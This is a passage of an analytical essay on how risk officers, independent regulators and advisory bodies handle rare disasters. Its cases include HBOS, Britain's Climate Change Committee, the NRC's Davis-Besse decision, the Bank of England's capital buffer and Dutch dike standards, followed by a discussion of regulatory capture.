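Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. In 2009 he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned his superiors the bank was growing too fast. He said the chief executive had dismissed him in 2004 and replaced him with someone who had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and another bank took it over. Moore's account is disputed because an investigation that HBOS commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG did not support his complaints. Even if he was right,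 one case is not enough evidence that a more powerful risk officer would have prevented the losses.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and had higher pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had members with banking experience.

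Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The link between a strong risk function and lower tail risk also held over the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied several hundred American banks, including many smaller ones, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in 2007–08 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks that scored well on ordinary measures of good governance, such as having more independent directors, did no better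 and sometimes did worse. One likely reason is that boards were pressing managers for higher profits before the crisis.

Cautious banks may be more likely to give their risk officers power. Suppose that half of all banks are cautious and lose 10% of their value in a crisis, while the other half are reckless and lose 30%, whatever their risk officers do. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the reckless ones have a powerful risk officer, banks with such an officer will lose 14% on average and the others 26%. Powerful risk officers would appear to reduce losses by 12 percentage points even though they had no effect.

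Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time. This removes the effect of fixed differences in temperament, but not the effect of a new chief executive who wants both less risk and a stronger risk officer. The bias can also run the other way, since a bank that knows it is taking large risks has more reason to hire a good risk officer, and the studies would then understate the benefit. The evidence makes it plausible that status matters but does not establish how much.

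The evidence from banks also concerns milder risks than those in a national register. The worst 5% of trading days come to about thirteen days a year, so a bank's directors regularly see the results of their risk officer's work. They also own shares in the bank, which lose value if they ignore a warning that proves correct. Ministers get no such regular feedback and have no similar financial stake. Even banks sometimes leave the job vacant. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds, and it failed in March 2023.

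Parliament, which can dismiss a government, is the nearest equivalent to a bank's board. On the evidence of Aebi and colleagues, a government chief risk officer should report to Parliament as well as to a minister. The analogy is imperfect because most members of the House of Commons who could act on a bad report belong to the governing party and might prefer not to read it.

### The Climate Change Committee

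Britain already has a body with much of the status that Hallett wanted. The Climate Change Act of 2008 created the committee that McGregor and colleagues compared with the Bank of England's. The committee recommends five-year limits on the country's emissions, called carbon budgets, and Parliament sets each one about twelve years before it begins. The limit for 2033–37 became law in June 2021. Every June the committee reports to Parliament on whether the country is on course to meet its budgets, and the government has to reply by 15 October.

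Ministers can choose a different limit from the one the committee recommends, but they must publish their reasons. They can loosen an existing limit only if circumstances have changed significantly, and only after asking for the committee's advice. In 2011, soon after the Act passed, the cabinet was divided over the limit for 2023–27 and accepted the committee's figure only on condition that the government would review it in 2014. The committee then advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a looser limit, and the government kept the limit.

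This is probably the clearest case of an adviser holding a British government to an earlier plan. Opponents of the limit inside the government had a date on which to attack it, but they would have had to claim publicly, against the committee's analysis, that the facts had changed. The limit was also still nine years away, so keeping it required little of that government.

Britain has met all three of the budgets that have ended.

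| Period | Limit (million tonnes) | Emissions counted against it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

The committee cannot take credit for all of this. The recession after 2008 reduced emissions in the first period, and the pandemic reduced them in the third. Accounting rules for the European permit market also affected the totals. Coal supplied about two-fifths of British electricity in 2012 and almost none a decade later, partly because the Treasury added a tax on carbon from power stations. Limits are easier to meet when the cheapest cuts come first, and heating and farming are harder to change than power stations. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts Britain needed to meet its 2030 target.

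Courts have enforced parts of the Act, which the committee cannot do. Ministers must prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and campaigners sued over two successive plans. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had not adequately explained how its policies would add up to the required cuts. It rejected the replacement plan in 2024, partly because the minister had received too little information about the risk that policies would fail. The rulings made it harder for ministers to adopt a target and leave their successors to work out how to meet it, though the judges did not order any particular cut in emissions.

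*The Influence of Climate Change Advisory Bodies on Political Debates* (2021), by Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan, drew on debates and interviews to examine how members of Parliament used the committee's work. Politicians from different parties treated it as a trusted source and cited it when they argued for stronger policy. This is evidence that the committee influenced political debate. It is harder to show that the committee lowered emissions, because no similar country passed the same law without a committee.

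The Act also requires the committee to check how well the country is preparing for floods, heatwaves and other effects of climate change. The adviser, the law and the publicity are much the same as for emissions, but preparedness has no numerical limit. In 2023 the committee found fully credible plans for only 5 of the 45 outcomes it examined. Preparing for disasters is more like this work than like carbon budgets, so a national risk office would probably struggle unless Parliament gave it something definite to check, such as a stock of protective equipment or a date for finishing a flood barrier.

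Ministers can weaken the committee without changing the law. After Lord Deben stepped down as chair in 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for about two years. The committee could still publish reports under an interim chair, so the gap did less harm than the vacancy that ended Israel's commission for future generations.

The Act now has powerful opponents. Only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008, and the Conservatives, then in opposition, supported it. In October 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if they won the next general election, which is due by August 2029. Reform UK, another party of the right, also opposes the target of cutting net emissions to zero. A government with a secure majority could repeal the Act as quickly as it could end the Bank of England's independence. The duty to explain a refusal works when voters would hold the refusal against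 the government, so it would do little to restrain a party that had campaigned on repeal and won.

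## How independent regulators have handled rare disasters

Unlike the Climate Change Committee, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a power station, and for its first fifty years the law protected its members from dismissal. Its record shows how officials handle rare disasters when they can enforce decisions as well as criticise ministers publicly. Britain's financial regulators and the Dutch flood authorities, which have quite different protection, provide two more examples.

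### A number for acceptable risk

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to take over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Licence holders pay fees that cover nearly all of the agency's costs, but Congress still sets its budget every year. The commission therefore had better protection from presidents than from Congress or the industry.

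The law requires "adequate protection" of the public and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide what that means. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the agency's attempts to define that standard numerically. Early regulators imagined the worst accidents they thought possible and required designs that could survive them. They did not estimate the remaining risk, and had no method for doing so until 1975. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its aims better.

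In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two safety objectives for nuclear plants. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of it, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people living within ten miles. Americans have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective allows a plant to add a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

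Engineers estimate a risk that small by listing the ways an accident could start and multiplying the chance of each by the chance that the safety systems would then fail. To make the objectives easier to apply, the commission adopted a benchmark for core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. This benchmark is strict for a single reactor but less so for a whole country. If each of about 94 American reactors only just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere would be 0.9% a year and 31% over forty years. In 1990 the commission reported that the plants it had sampled were safer than the two objectives required.

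The NRC also decided that year that the risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In a later decision, it repeated that the numbers were "goals" and not limits. Officials use them to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. Treating the numbers as goals was prudent, because the objectives leave out sabotage and the estimates rest on guesses about human error. But it left officials with no level of risk at which they had to act.

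### Scoring near misses

According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up a programme in the summer of 1979 to study precursors, meaning events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. Companies must report certain failures to the agency. Analysts then calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. They generally call an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, "important" if it is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

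Companies filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts set aside 141 after an initial review and found nine accident precursors among the rest. They added a tenth from an inspection of a fault that no company report had covered.

Scoring events by risk captures differences in severity that a count misses. Analysts identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history, while an earlier NRC report listed 138 for the decade it covered. However, two events in which plants lost their outside electricity supply made up about 65% of the total risk from all 74, and an index of that total risk shows no significant trend over the decade. Someone who looked only at the ten-year totals would think the industry was getting safer faster than the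 index suggests.

The programme cannot score a fault that nobody has found. According to the earlier report, the last significant precursor occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Analysts could score it only after workers had discovered the damage.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 engineers found cracks running around some of the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of a reactor at Oconee in South Carolina. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to the operators of all 69 reactors of this general type. It asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. According to a 2002 report by the NRC's inspector general, reproduced in Arora (2013), staff said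 that the deadline was not based on scientific analysis and that they had chosen it to give companies five months to arrange a shutdown.

By November, ten of the twelve most exposed plants had inspected their nozzles or agreed to do so on time, and the NRC had given another plant nineteen extra days. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. It told senior officials that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might affect the winter electricity supply. Yet all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles.

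In mid-November the NRC's head of reactor regulation sent the agency's executive director a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down, with a memo calling operation past December without an inspection "unacceptable". GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, reports that officials then told FirstEnergy the order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could do to change their minds. The next day the company offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand, and to shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Staff did think a dedicated operator would make a real difference, but they later learned that this operator would have other duties. The NRC accepted the offer within days and dropped the order.

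On 7 March 2002, while the plant was shut down, the company discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

Before accepting the delay, the staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break off and a 1 in 370 chance that a break would damage the core, which together give about 1 in 18,500 a year. At that rate, the nozzles roughly doubled the plant's existing estimated risk, bringing it to about the 1 in 10,000 benchmark. For seven more weeks of operation, the staff estimated a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage from the nozzles, although scaling down the yearly figure gives about 1 in 140,000. Either seven-week figure makes the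 delay look trivial.

Engineers advising GAO found that NRC staff had left corrosion of the lid out of the calculation. The staff also had not estimated the margin of error, which the engineers thought would have been too large for the result to be of much use. French operators had found this kind of corrosion in the previous decade, and a 1994 NRC memo recognised the danger but concluded that it was not urgent because corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten a lid. Seven years later, the agency's inspections still did not fully cover this kind of corrosion.

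Here independent officials used the same argument that elected governments use to put off building a dike. The officials also believed that they needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the licence, but they could get that evidence only by shutting the plant down.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported that the inspector general also found officials had "strong justification" to close the plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism in NRC (2003), pointing out that the agency had always allowed companies to justify a later date and that the inspector general had not challenged the staff's technical assessment. GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made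 the decision.

No politician seems to have intervened, so protection from dismissal made no difference. The agency relied on FirstEnergy for its facts, as it acknowledged in its reply to GAO (NRC, 2004). It rated the company a "good performer" while the acid was probably corroding the reactor lid, and therefore inspected the plant less. In 2000, an inspector based at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the lid but did not understand what they meant. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the regulator.

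The company ran the reactor for seven more weeks, but then lost two years of operation because the NRC did not let it restart until March 2004. The NRC later required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise corrosion. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance on when to shut a plant down.

### Three votes to two

The NRC acted faster after Fukushima, where a tsunami in March 2011 overtopped a Japanese plant's defences and three reactor cores melted. Within a year it ordered every American plant to have portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor if the installed equipment failed. It also told companies to recalculate their plants' flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and many found worse hazards than the designers had assumed.

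The agency's staff then drafted a rule that would have made companies protect the new emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority said the agency could still order improvements at individual plants where needed. The dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that a plant could now legally prepare for a smaller flood than its own engineers expected.

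The majority's reasoning followed from the NRC's rules for existing plants. The NRC can impose any new requirement needed for adequate protection, whatever the cost. For other requirements, it has to show that the change would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. In 1983 the commission valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000, and it has since raised the figure. Person-rems measure the combined radiation dose of everyone exposed.

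Suppose a flood wall would cut the yearly chance of a major release by 1 in 100,000 for twenty years, and the release would expose the public to 5 million person-rem. The wall would avert an average of 1,000 person-rem, worth $1 million at the 1983 value of $1,000 per person-rem. If the wall cost $5 million, the NRC could not require it on cost-benefit grounds. If new flood estimates made the release ten times as likely, the wall would be worth $10 million and would pass. The choice between old and new hazard estimates can therefore decide the result of the cost-benefit test.

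President Trump had appointed two of the three majority commissioners the year before, without dismissing anyone. The divided commission then stopped the agency from following its staff's recommendation.

### The price of caution

Critics more often accuse the NRC of being too strict than too lax. American companies almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million to get its first design approved.

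It is hard to say how much of this is the regulator's fault. Companies had begun cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. At Vogtle, builders started with an unfinished design and the main contractor went bankrupt. A 2020 study of American nuclear construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety requirements were one of several causes of rising costs, and that spending on items such as engineering and on-site supervision explained most of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Stricter rules can also add to that spending, so the two causes are hard to separate.

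If regulation did keep reactors from being built, people may have died as a result. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A large reactor generates about 8 billion a year, so one that replaced coal would have saved between 8 and 160 lives a year. If a core accident would kill 1,000 people and the chance of one was at the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, such accidents would kill an average of 0.1 people a year. The benefit would be smaller today, because a new American reactor would mostly replace gas or compete with solar power, both much cleaner than old coal plants.

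The same calculation leaves out land that people could not return to, and the fact that people fear one large accident more than many small harms. Still, an agency responsible only for reactor accidents has little reason to count deaths from coal. Under its goals, the NRC is supposed to compare nuclear power with other ways of making electricity, but no one holds its commissioners responsible for reactors that never open.

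Congress changed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's incentives in 2024. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes the commission's job as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months and reconsider how it estimates harm from low doses of radiation. He also ordered it to cut its advisory committee's work to the legal minimum. The following month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without giving a cause. *Slaughter* has since removed the legal obstacle to such dismissals.

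Given the evidence about coal, faster licensing may be an improvement. But the president can now get it by threatening the commissioners' jobs, and could block a reactor shutdown the same way. Some of the NRC's older programs were still running in 2026, and the agency released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that June. It will take years to learn whether staff will be as willing to report bad news under the new arrangement.

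### Capital for banks, but not for pension funds

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments created bodies to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole, a job known as macroprudential policy. Britain's is the Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament placed inside the Bank of England in 2013. Its voting members are senior Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five outsiders. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote. The Treasury writes to the committee at least once a year to set out the government's economic policy, so politicians influence the committee's goals but leave it to choose the means.

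The committee's main tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra money from shareholders that banks must hold in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. When the rate is 2%, a bank with £100 billion of loans, adjusted for risk, needs £2 billion more capital. If a recession causes £2 billion of losses, the committee can cut the rate to zero so that the bank can absorb them without having to reduce lending.

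| Decision | Rate the committee set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5%, from March 2017 | Cancelled in July 2016, after the Brexit vote |
| June and November 2017 | 0.5%, then 1% | Both took effect in 2018 |
| December 2019 | 2%, from December 2020 | Cancelled in March 2020, when the committee cut the rate to 0% |
| December 2021 and July 2022 | 1%, then 2% | Took effect in December 2022 and July 2023 |

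Banks normally get a year's notice of an increase in the capital buffer they must hold, while a cut applies at once. A shock during that year may therefore give the committee a good reason to cancel the increase. Two of its first four increases never took effect. When the pandemic arrived, banks held a buffer of 1%, half of what the committee had recently decided they needed.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the countercyclical capital buffer rate in calm years, against the wishes of banks that would have preferred to use the money. The Bank said that releasing the buffer in 2020 could support up to £190 billion of lending. Lending did hold up that year, but the government was also guaranteeing loans to businesses, so nobody can say how much the buffer contributed.

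The committee has kept the cost of the buffer fairly low. If shareholders expect an annual return 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, a 2% buffer adds about 0.1 percentage points to the average cost of a loan.

The committee dealt less well with a danger outside the banks. Many British pension funds had borrowed to buy long-dated government bonds, whose value rises and falls with that of the pensions the funds owe. Suppose a fund puts £100 million of its own money and £200 million of borrowed money into bonds that lose about 20% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. After such a rise, the bonds are worth £240 million and the fund has £40 million of its own money left. Its bonds are now worth six times its own money, up from three times. To get back to three, it must sell £120 million of bonds, and if many funds sell together, prices fall again.

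In 2018 the committee had reviewed how investors who relied on borrowing would cope with a sharp rise in interest rates, and had asked other regulators to monitor those investors better. It had no direct power over pension funds, which answered to the Pensions Regulator, and most of the investment vehicles that held the borrowed positions were based in Ireland or Luxembourg. In September 2022, after Liz Truss's government announced its tax cuts, interest rates on thirty-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days.

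The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the forced selling and later sold them at a profit. In March 2023 the committee recommended that the vehicles hold enough cash and collateral to survive a rise in bond yields of about 2.5 percentage points. Stopping the panic was easier than preventing it, because the Bank could buy bonds but could not limit the funds' borrowing. If a regulator has power over only one industry, the risk may grow in another.

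Many countries besides Britain had the buffer at the same time, so their use of it can be compared. The economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found that countries were more likely to raise it if they had a financial stability committee with strong powers and few member agencies. Countries were even more likely to raise it if that committee or the finance ministry set the rate. Giving the decision to an independent central bank did not have the same effect.

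The use of the countercyclical capital buffer for banks fits poorly with the theory that elected politicians put off protective measures and officials insulated from politics don't. Switzerland and Norway were among the first countries to use the buffer, in 2013, and in both, ministers made the decision after advice from the central bank. The Federal Reserve, one of the world's most insulated institutions, kept the American buffer at zero throughout the years before the pandemic.

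One explanation is that officials hesitate to impose costs on voters and banks without political cover, which ministers can provide. Another is that countries worried about a housing boom were more willing both to set up strong committees and to raise the buffer, in which case the committees themselves may have mattered little. Edge and Liang's data do not rule out the second explanation. They also measure only whether a country used the tool, not how well.

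### Dikes with a legal failure rate

The Netherlands has repeatedly delayed flood protection despite centuries of experience with floods. In the 1930s and 1940s Johan van Veen, an engineer in the national water authority, warned that many sea dikes in the south-west were too low. War and reconstruction took priority, and in February 1953 the sea broke through and killed 1,836 people. Work to strengthen the river dikes also slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, when residents objected to losing houses and landscape. It sped up after high water in 1995 forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes.

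Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. The authorities derive these limits from the rule that, by 2050, nobody who lives behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. For example, if half the residents would leave in time and a flood would kill 1% of those who stayed, it would kill one resident in 200, so the dike's yearly chance of failing can be at most 1 in 500. Stretches that protect more people or property have stricter limits, down to 1 in 100,000 a year, and the limit for the dike by the Borssele nuclear power station is 1 in a million.

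Each stretch also has a warning level, usually about three times as strict as the legal minimum. A dike that no longer meets the warning level is still lawful, but its manager has to report it and start planning repairs. Dutch standards are therefore more specific than the NRC's benchmark, which describes an aim for reactors in general. The Dutch numbers share the weaknesses of the American ones because they also depend on engineers' estimates of probabilities, but the Dutch engineers have centuries of water levels to work from.

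Most of the protection comes from how money and duties are arranged. Water boards are regional authorities with their own elections, and the oldest date from the Middle Ages. They maintain most dikes, raise their own taxes, and must assess every dike at least once every twelve years. Through the national Delta Fund, which began in 2013, the government sets aside more than €1 billion a year for water (0.1% to 0.2% of national income) and budgets more than a decade ahead. The government and the water boards split the cost of strengthening dikes equally.

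The Delta Commissioner, the best-known official in the system, has little formal power and cannot spend money or overrule a minister. The post was created after a government committee recommended it in 2008. The commissioner proposes a programme each year, and the minister sends it to parliament with the budget. In the previous section's terms, the commissioner is an adviser, supported by a legal standard, a fund and a date.

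Parliament can still cut the fund, since it votes on the budget every year. In 2011 the national government was short of money and passed part of the cost of dikes to the water boards. The work continued because the boards could tax residents for it, and people who live below sea level rarely object to paying.

Progress is slower than the target requires. About 2,000 of the country's 3,500 kilometres of main flood defences need strengthening by 2050, or roughly 55 kilometres a year from the start of the current programme in 2014. By the mid-2020s, the programme had strengthened a few hundred kilometres at most. Costs had risen, and planners had trouble finding engineers and getting permits. Because the legal deadline is not until 2050, earlier governments can fall behind without missing it.

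Floods in July 2021 tested part of the Dutch flood defenses. The river Meuse reached a record height for summer, and the main dikes held. Smaller rivers flooded the town of Valkenburg and caused hundreds of millions of euros in damage, but nobody in the Netherlands died. More than 180 people died in Germany and about 40 in Belgium. Much of that difference came from heavier rain and steeper valleys in those countries, so the death tolls do not measure how good the Dutch dikes are.

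### What three records can support

In all three fields, officials identified the danger years before they dealt with it. The NRC described corrosion of reactor lids in 1994, the Bank of England examined pension funds' borrowing in 2018, and Van Veen warned about the sea dikes long before the 1953 flood. Someone needed both the duty and the power to act on these warnings, and better forecasting would not have helped much.

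The current Dutch arrangement goes furthest towards that, and it relies less on independent officials than the other two. A dike that fails its test goes on the repair list whether or not anyone is alarmed that year. At Davis-Besse, protected officials had full discretion and chose to wait. This suggests that a rule for when to act can matter as much as protection from politicians, at least where engineers can say in advance what a failing dike or reactor looks like. The evidence is a few cases, and the Dutch rule has been in force only since 2017.

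How people learn about such bodies also distorts the evidence. Suppose independence either raises the chance of handling a danger well from 50% to 70% or makes no difference. Three successes out of three would be 2.7 times as likely if independence helps, and would move an observer from 50% to 73% confidence that it does. But if writers chose the three cases because they were famous successes, the observer should not move at all. Davis-Besse, by contrast, is famous as a failure, and the many ordinary shutdowns that the NRC ordered on time attract no investigators.

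A long run without disaster does not show that a regulator is effective, since a lax regulator would probably have the same record. Countries also do not adopt protections at random. A country with a third of its land below sea level would probably build good dikes under almost any constitution.

The three records include no similar danger under politicians' direct control for comparison. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It did worse than the NRC, but Japan also has bigger earthquakes and tsunamis. The US Army Corps of Engineers builds the flood defences that Congress pays for. After Hurricane Katrina, it rebuilt those around New Orleans, at a cost of about $14 billion, to withstand a storm with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year. The standard then in force for the most populated part of the Dutch coast was 1 in 10,000.

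Politics may explain some of that gap, but so may the value of what the dikes protect. Several million people and the centre of the Dutch economy justify far more spending than one American city. A fair test would compare places with similar wealth and exposure. The buffer for banks comes closest to that, and finance ministries did at least as well with it as central banks.

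## Regulatory capture and defences against it

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees. Officials are exposed to it even when politicians cannot dismiss them. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running in 2001, the law protected its commissioners from dismissal, but its staff relied on the plant's owner for information.

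### How an industry gains influence

George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose that weakening a rule would save five companies a total of $1 billion and cost 330 million people a total of $2 billion. Each company would gain $200 million and each person would lose about $6. The companies will hire lobbyists, but few people will campaign over $6, so the companies may win even though the public loses twice as much as they gain. Stigler also thought that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out.

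Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a volume of studies on capture, that companies now probably put more effort into weakening rules, which they call corrosive capture.

In the United States, money influences agencies mainly through donations to the campaigns of legislators who oversee them and vote on their budgets, and seldom through bribes to officials. Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) cites Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001 and recalled constant threats from Congress to cut its budget if it pursued strict rules.

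Officials may favour the companies they regulate because those companies are often their most likely next employers. Companies also know more than the regulator about their own products, so officials have to ask them for information. Officials who spend their days with industry staff may also come to share their outlook, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. An official captured in this way sincerely believes that helping the industry serves the public.

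Moss and Carpenter warn against seeing capture everywhere. They call capture strong if it makes a regulation worse than no regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. If a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and industry influence reduces its value by 30, the capture is weak because the rule is still worth 30. If industry influence reduces its value by 70, the capture is strong because the public would be better off without the rule. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

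Closer study has cast doubt on some famous examples of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out rivals. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision. A decision that benefits an industry is therefore weak evidence of capture unless we also know how the industry brought it about.

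### Why protection from presidents is not enough

Barkow argues that lawyers pay too much attention to whether a president can dismiss an agency's leaders. Protection from dismissal helps against industry, because companies can ask a president to get rid of an inconvenient official. But companies can also lobby Congress, sue the agency or offer its staff jobs. The leaders of the Consumer Product Safety Commission had this protection, and the agency could send its budget request straight to Congress, yet it went decades without a budget increase.

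Barkow recommends features that give the public more weight against a well-organised industry, such as a separate source of funding, required qualifications for appointees, limits on their later jobs, and public advocates within the agency. She also values overlap between the agency's powers and those of state officials. For example, New York's attorney general acted before the SEC against abusive trading in mutual funds and against investment banks that influenced their analysts' reports.

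After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the leaders of most regulators from dismissal, but it can still write many of Barkow's features into law. A role for state officials may be the most useful of these, because the president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general.

Researchers disagree about whether White House review of draft rules helps prevent capture. Barkow, drawing on work by Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, argues that companies can influence the reviewers as easily as they can influence the agency, and with less publicity. Revesz and Michael Livermore later argued in Moss and Carpenter's volume that the reviewing office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. However, this does not protect the office from a president who sides with a company.

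Legislators can add these defences more easily to a new agency than to one that an industry already dominates. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley 2010), a reply to Barkow, therefore suggests creating a body within the executive branch to investigate capture. In the strongest version of the proposal, the government would have to carry out the body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected. The industry could then no longer block reforms by stalling Congress, but the president would control the investigators.

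### Why rare disasters make capture easier

An inspector who spends 200 days a year with a company's staff will spend 6,000 days with them over a thirty-year career. If the company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, the chance of one during that career is about 3%. The inspector will personally know the people burdened by caution, but will probably never meet anyone it saved.

The victims of a future disaster cannot organise, because nobody knows who they are. Relatives of people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes campaigned effectively for stricter aircraft certification, but only after the crashes. Newspapers also respond to harm that has already happened. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after reporters had covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York State. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found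 that American mine inspectors become stricter after well-publicised disasters. Where disasters are very rare, inspectors may go a whole career without one to make them stricter.

Courts can strike down a decision that favours an industry, but only if someone with a legal right to sue brings the case. A company ordered to spend $50 million on safety can show harm much more easily than a resident whose yearly risk of death has risen by 1 in 100,000.

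### Three regulators with conflicting duties

In Japan, the industry captured the nuclear regulator largely through careers and a shared outlook. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between promoting the industry and regulating it. Some retired into posts at electricity companies. In 2008 Tepco, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant's designers had assumed. Tepco gave the regulator this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. An investigation for Japan's parliament concluded that the regulators had known since 2006 that flooding could cut off the plant's power, and that the industry had captured them.

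In September 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan moved nuclear safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. Parliament must approve its five commissioners, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted. That year the authority refused permission to restart one at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The new structure may explain this caution, but so may public fear after the accident, which would have made any regulator stricter.

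The US Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and inspected their operations for safety. Some of its staff accepted gifts from the industry. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. On 20 April 2010, after the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig misread a pressure test for which the agency had no rules, an explosion killed eleven people and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

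Gifts and job offers were only part of the problem. Christopher Carrigan's study in Moss and Carpenter's volume shows that the agency had aims that were hard to combine, because voters and legislators wanted oil and revenue as well as safety. By October 2011, the Interior Department had split the agency into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. The split removed the clearest conflict, but in 2016 Congress's auditors still found long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations and enforcement.

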